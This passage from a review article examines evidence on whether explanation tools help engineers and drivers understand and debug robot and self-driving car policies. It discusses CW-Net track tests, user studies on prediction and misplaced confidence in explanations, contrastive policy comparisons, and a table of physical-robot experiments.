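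Removing the cone was a contrastive test. The driver thought the car had stopped rather than driven on because of the cone. If so, it should have driven on once the cone was gone. It didn't, which ruled out the driver's explanation but didn't by itself confirm that the phantom vehicle was the cause. A direct check would be to hold the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" low and see whether the planner still stops the car. Engineers can do this with CW-Net because every trajectory depends on the concept scores.

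In the second case, the car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up zone. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report, says the score for "close to another vehicle" was raised there. When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. This is better evidence for the displayed concept than the cone test, because the score and the behaviour changed together. Moving the car also changes what else its sensors detect, so the parked vehicles are the likely cause but not the only possible one.

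In the cyclist case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked.

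An engineer who sorted these runs by outcome would have labeled them successes and might have used one as a foil. The low score led to the right suspicion but didn't reveal the full cause, since it could equally have meant that the cameras had missed the cyclist. Finding the missing connection took further analysis.

These faults occurred naturally, which makes the track tests more realistic than most of the evidence from robot arms. But the tests covered only three situations and one type of planner, and involved a few people who knew the car well.

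### Can people predict the car better?

The researchers also ran online studies. In one, nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts watched recordings of the car and received different amounts of information about its concepts. In another, on situational awareness, the researchers analysed 99 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. They compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is useful because any extra information on a screen might help people pay attention.

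In both studies, participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concept explanations. In the 99-person study, their predictions also improved for surprising events, and Centrum.cz reports that explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first guess. However, a person was driving when the car recorded that study's public-road scenes, so participants weren't predicting the behaviour of a car that the planner was steering through traffic.

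Better prediction may not prevent accidents. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. It also reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and a driver who is reading a display may react later. An engineer who studies the log afterwards has time to interpret them, so the case for using CW-Net to debug failures is currently stronger than the case for using it to warn drivers.

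### Feeling informed and being informed

User studies of other explanations suggest that people are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people a simulated wheeled robot in virtual reality. The robot's policy had learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles using lidar. The software computed how strongly each distance reading affected the robot's forward speed and outlined the objects responsible in white, with thicker outlines for stronger effects. After watching the robot drive for three seconds, participants ranked five objects by their importance to the policy. Each person did this 48 times, with and without the outlines, and with and without a display of the laser beams.

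The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of objects in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The average τ was 0.42 without the outlines and 0.52 with them. Five objects form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, the outlines raised the average from about 7.1 correct pairs to 7.6. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the "right" order came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines. The study therefore measures how well people read the display and doesn't test whether the scores describe the policy correctly.

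The laser beams had no significant effect on the rankings. Yet participants rated their own understanding of the robot's behaviour at 5.5 out of 7 with either the beams or the outlines alone, and at 4.6 with neither. Neither display significantly changed their reported trust in the robot.

Written explanations can produce the same illusion. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to copy an agent, extracted the tree's rules for the current situation, and had a language model turn them into a short text. The agents searched for victims in a simulated building made of grid squares. Twenty-nine people guessed an agent's next move, read an explanation and guessed again. Their odds of a correct guess were four times as high after reading an explanation based on the tree as without one. Explanations written by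 a human expert did not produce significantly different results.

The researchers also gave the language model examples of the agent's states and actions instead of the tree's rules. The odds of a correct guess were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with the example-based ones, which suggests that the example-based ones were worse than no explanation. Participants still showed no significant preference between the two, and they couldn't reliably spot invented facts in the explanations. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it would have been reasonable for another agent.

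An engineer should therefore not judge tools by asking colleagues which explanations they find helpful. The results are also a reason to be careful with written diagnoses such as MIND's, because a reader may not notice when one is wrong.

### Showing where two policies differ

The clearest evidence that a contrastive explanation improves decisions comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), in which people corrected an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the software selected a new policy that fitted the corrections, and participants decided whether to adopt it. The researchers warned them that the new policy could be worse than the old one. Of 308 recruits, 280 remained after exclusions.

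One group watched the old and new policies on the board where they had given their corrections. Another watched them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse across a set of 18 boards, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first group (p = 0.0002). The first group's result was below the 50% expected from guessing. People in that group had seen the problem they had corrected and often assumed that the agent had improved in general. The groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, at 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7.

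The result applies to the repaired bowl policy. Someone who only watches the old and new policies grasp the bowl under the lamp would approve the update and could miss that the robot now opens drawers less reliably. It is better to show the pair of runs in which the two versions differ most. But finding that pair is harder on a robot than on a grid, where each policy's exact score on every board is known. An engineer would have to run both versions on many tasks first, or compare their action chunks on logged observations.

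Some newer robot models generate a video of the expected future along with their actions, and this video could in principle warn of a coming error. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether the video helps to identify such an error beyond what the scene and the planned actions already show, and found no measurable benefit. But the labels came from two vision-language models instead of human annotators and were unreliable, so the question remains open.

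### A fairer test of an engineer's tools

Most of these participants predicted behaviour or chose between policies. Peng and colleagues' 20 participants came closer to an engineer's work because they had to identify why a simulated robot failed. In a stricter study, researchers would plant faults and ask participants to decide how to repair them.

For the bowl, the researchers could train several faulty policies on purpose. One would learn from demonstrations in which the gripper closes early whenever a lamp shines, and another from demonstrations in which the bowl is always on the left. Each of 48 engineers would get the logs of one faulty policy and choose among four repairs, and half would also get the diagnostic tool. If 18 of the 24 engineers with the tool chose the right repair, compared with 10 of the 24 without it, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.04, so even this large advantage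 would barely be significant at the usual 0.05 level. A smaller study would need several decisions from each engineer.

Retraining the policy with each chosen repair would then show whether the right choice also raises the success rate. A useful control group would receive a plausible but meaningless display, such as a heatmap from a different run. If that group does as well as the group with the real tool, the benefit comes from looking at the logs more carefully.

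### Evidence from physical robots

The table lists experiments in which researchers checked an explanation, or a repair related to one, on a physical machine. It leaves out detectors such as SAFE, which raise an alarm without giving a reason.

| Method or study | Machine | Physical trials | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART, by Majumdar and colleagues | Robot arm | More than 500 | Predicted success rates under 12 changes; new data for the worst ones raised success two- to sevenfold |
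| CUPID | Franka arm | 25 per policy on each task | Traced failures to a planted background cue; success rose from 44% to 84% |
| *ATHENA* | Robots on six tasks | 150 per policy | Choosing data raised success compared with random removal, but not clearly compared with using all the data |
| Policy Contrastive Decoding | Robot arm | 20 per task on six tasks | Average success doubled, without a diagnosis of single failures |
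| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* | UR5 arm | 10 per condition | Predicted the effect of the "low" neurons, but not of the "high" ones |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | UR10e arm | 102 with injected activations | Predicted which task the arm would attempt in most runs |
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro | Two robots | 180 drops on each | Predicted the results of cube drops, with a match of about 70% |
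| Remman and Lekkas | TurtleBot3 | 2 | Predicted the first movement, but not the rest of one run |
| MIND, by Ahmed and colleagues | Franka arm with a six-joint hand | 41 | None; it caught 8 of 11 stove failures but named the right type in 3 of 8 |
| CW-Net | Motional car | Three situations on a track | Helped a safety driver predict the car and exposed unplanned faults |

The trial counts are not directly comparable, because the 200 cube drops test one simple event and the 25 runs with a stacked book test data selection, retraining and execution together.

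CUPID has the strongest result among the robot-arm studies, because it identified a fault the researchers had built in and the repair then worked. Policy Contrastive Decoding also raised success rates, but it applies the same correction to every run, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone understood a particular failure. The steering and injection experiments didn't start from a robot that had failed on its own.

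MIND started from such failures, but CW-Net is the only entry in which an explanation led people to discover unplanned faults in a physical machine. However, CW-Net works on a planner with a built-in concept layer, and adding one to π0.5 might impair its manipulation skills.

### Diagnosis in regular service

Motional operates self-driving cars, and in the company's account Tomov writes that the explanation of the phantom vehicle helped the researchers resolve the problem. But the car was running an older experimental planner with a safety driver on board, so the diagnosis was made during development rather than in passenger service.

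In *Robotics & Vision*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, describes a project with a robotics team. It says it traced unstable behaviour to brittle internal features, found an information bottleneck midway through the model, and found that the model did not use many of the earlier observations it received. These findings are specific and plausible, but Goodfire does not name the team or the robot, or give success rates. It mentions corrections it proposed but does not say whether the team made them or whether they worked.

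A convincing account from an operator would describe the failure, the suspected cause and the experiment that confirmed it, and compare failure rates before and after the repair. The comparison is most reliable if part of the fleet keeps the old policy for a while, because the season, the customers and the objects also change.

Fleets can test repairs to rare failures faster than laboratories can. Suppose a robot fails once in 200 runs and a repair halves that rate. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 0.05 significance level requires about 9,400 runs of each version. A laboratory with one arm would need months to collect both sets, whereas 100 robots that each complete 100 runs a day would need two days.
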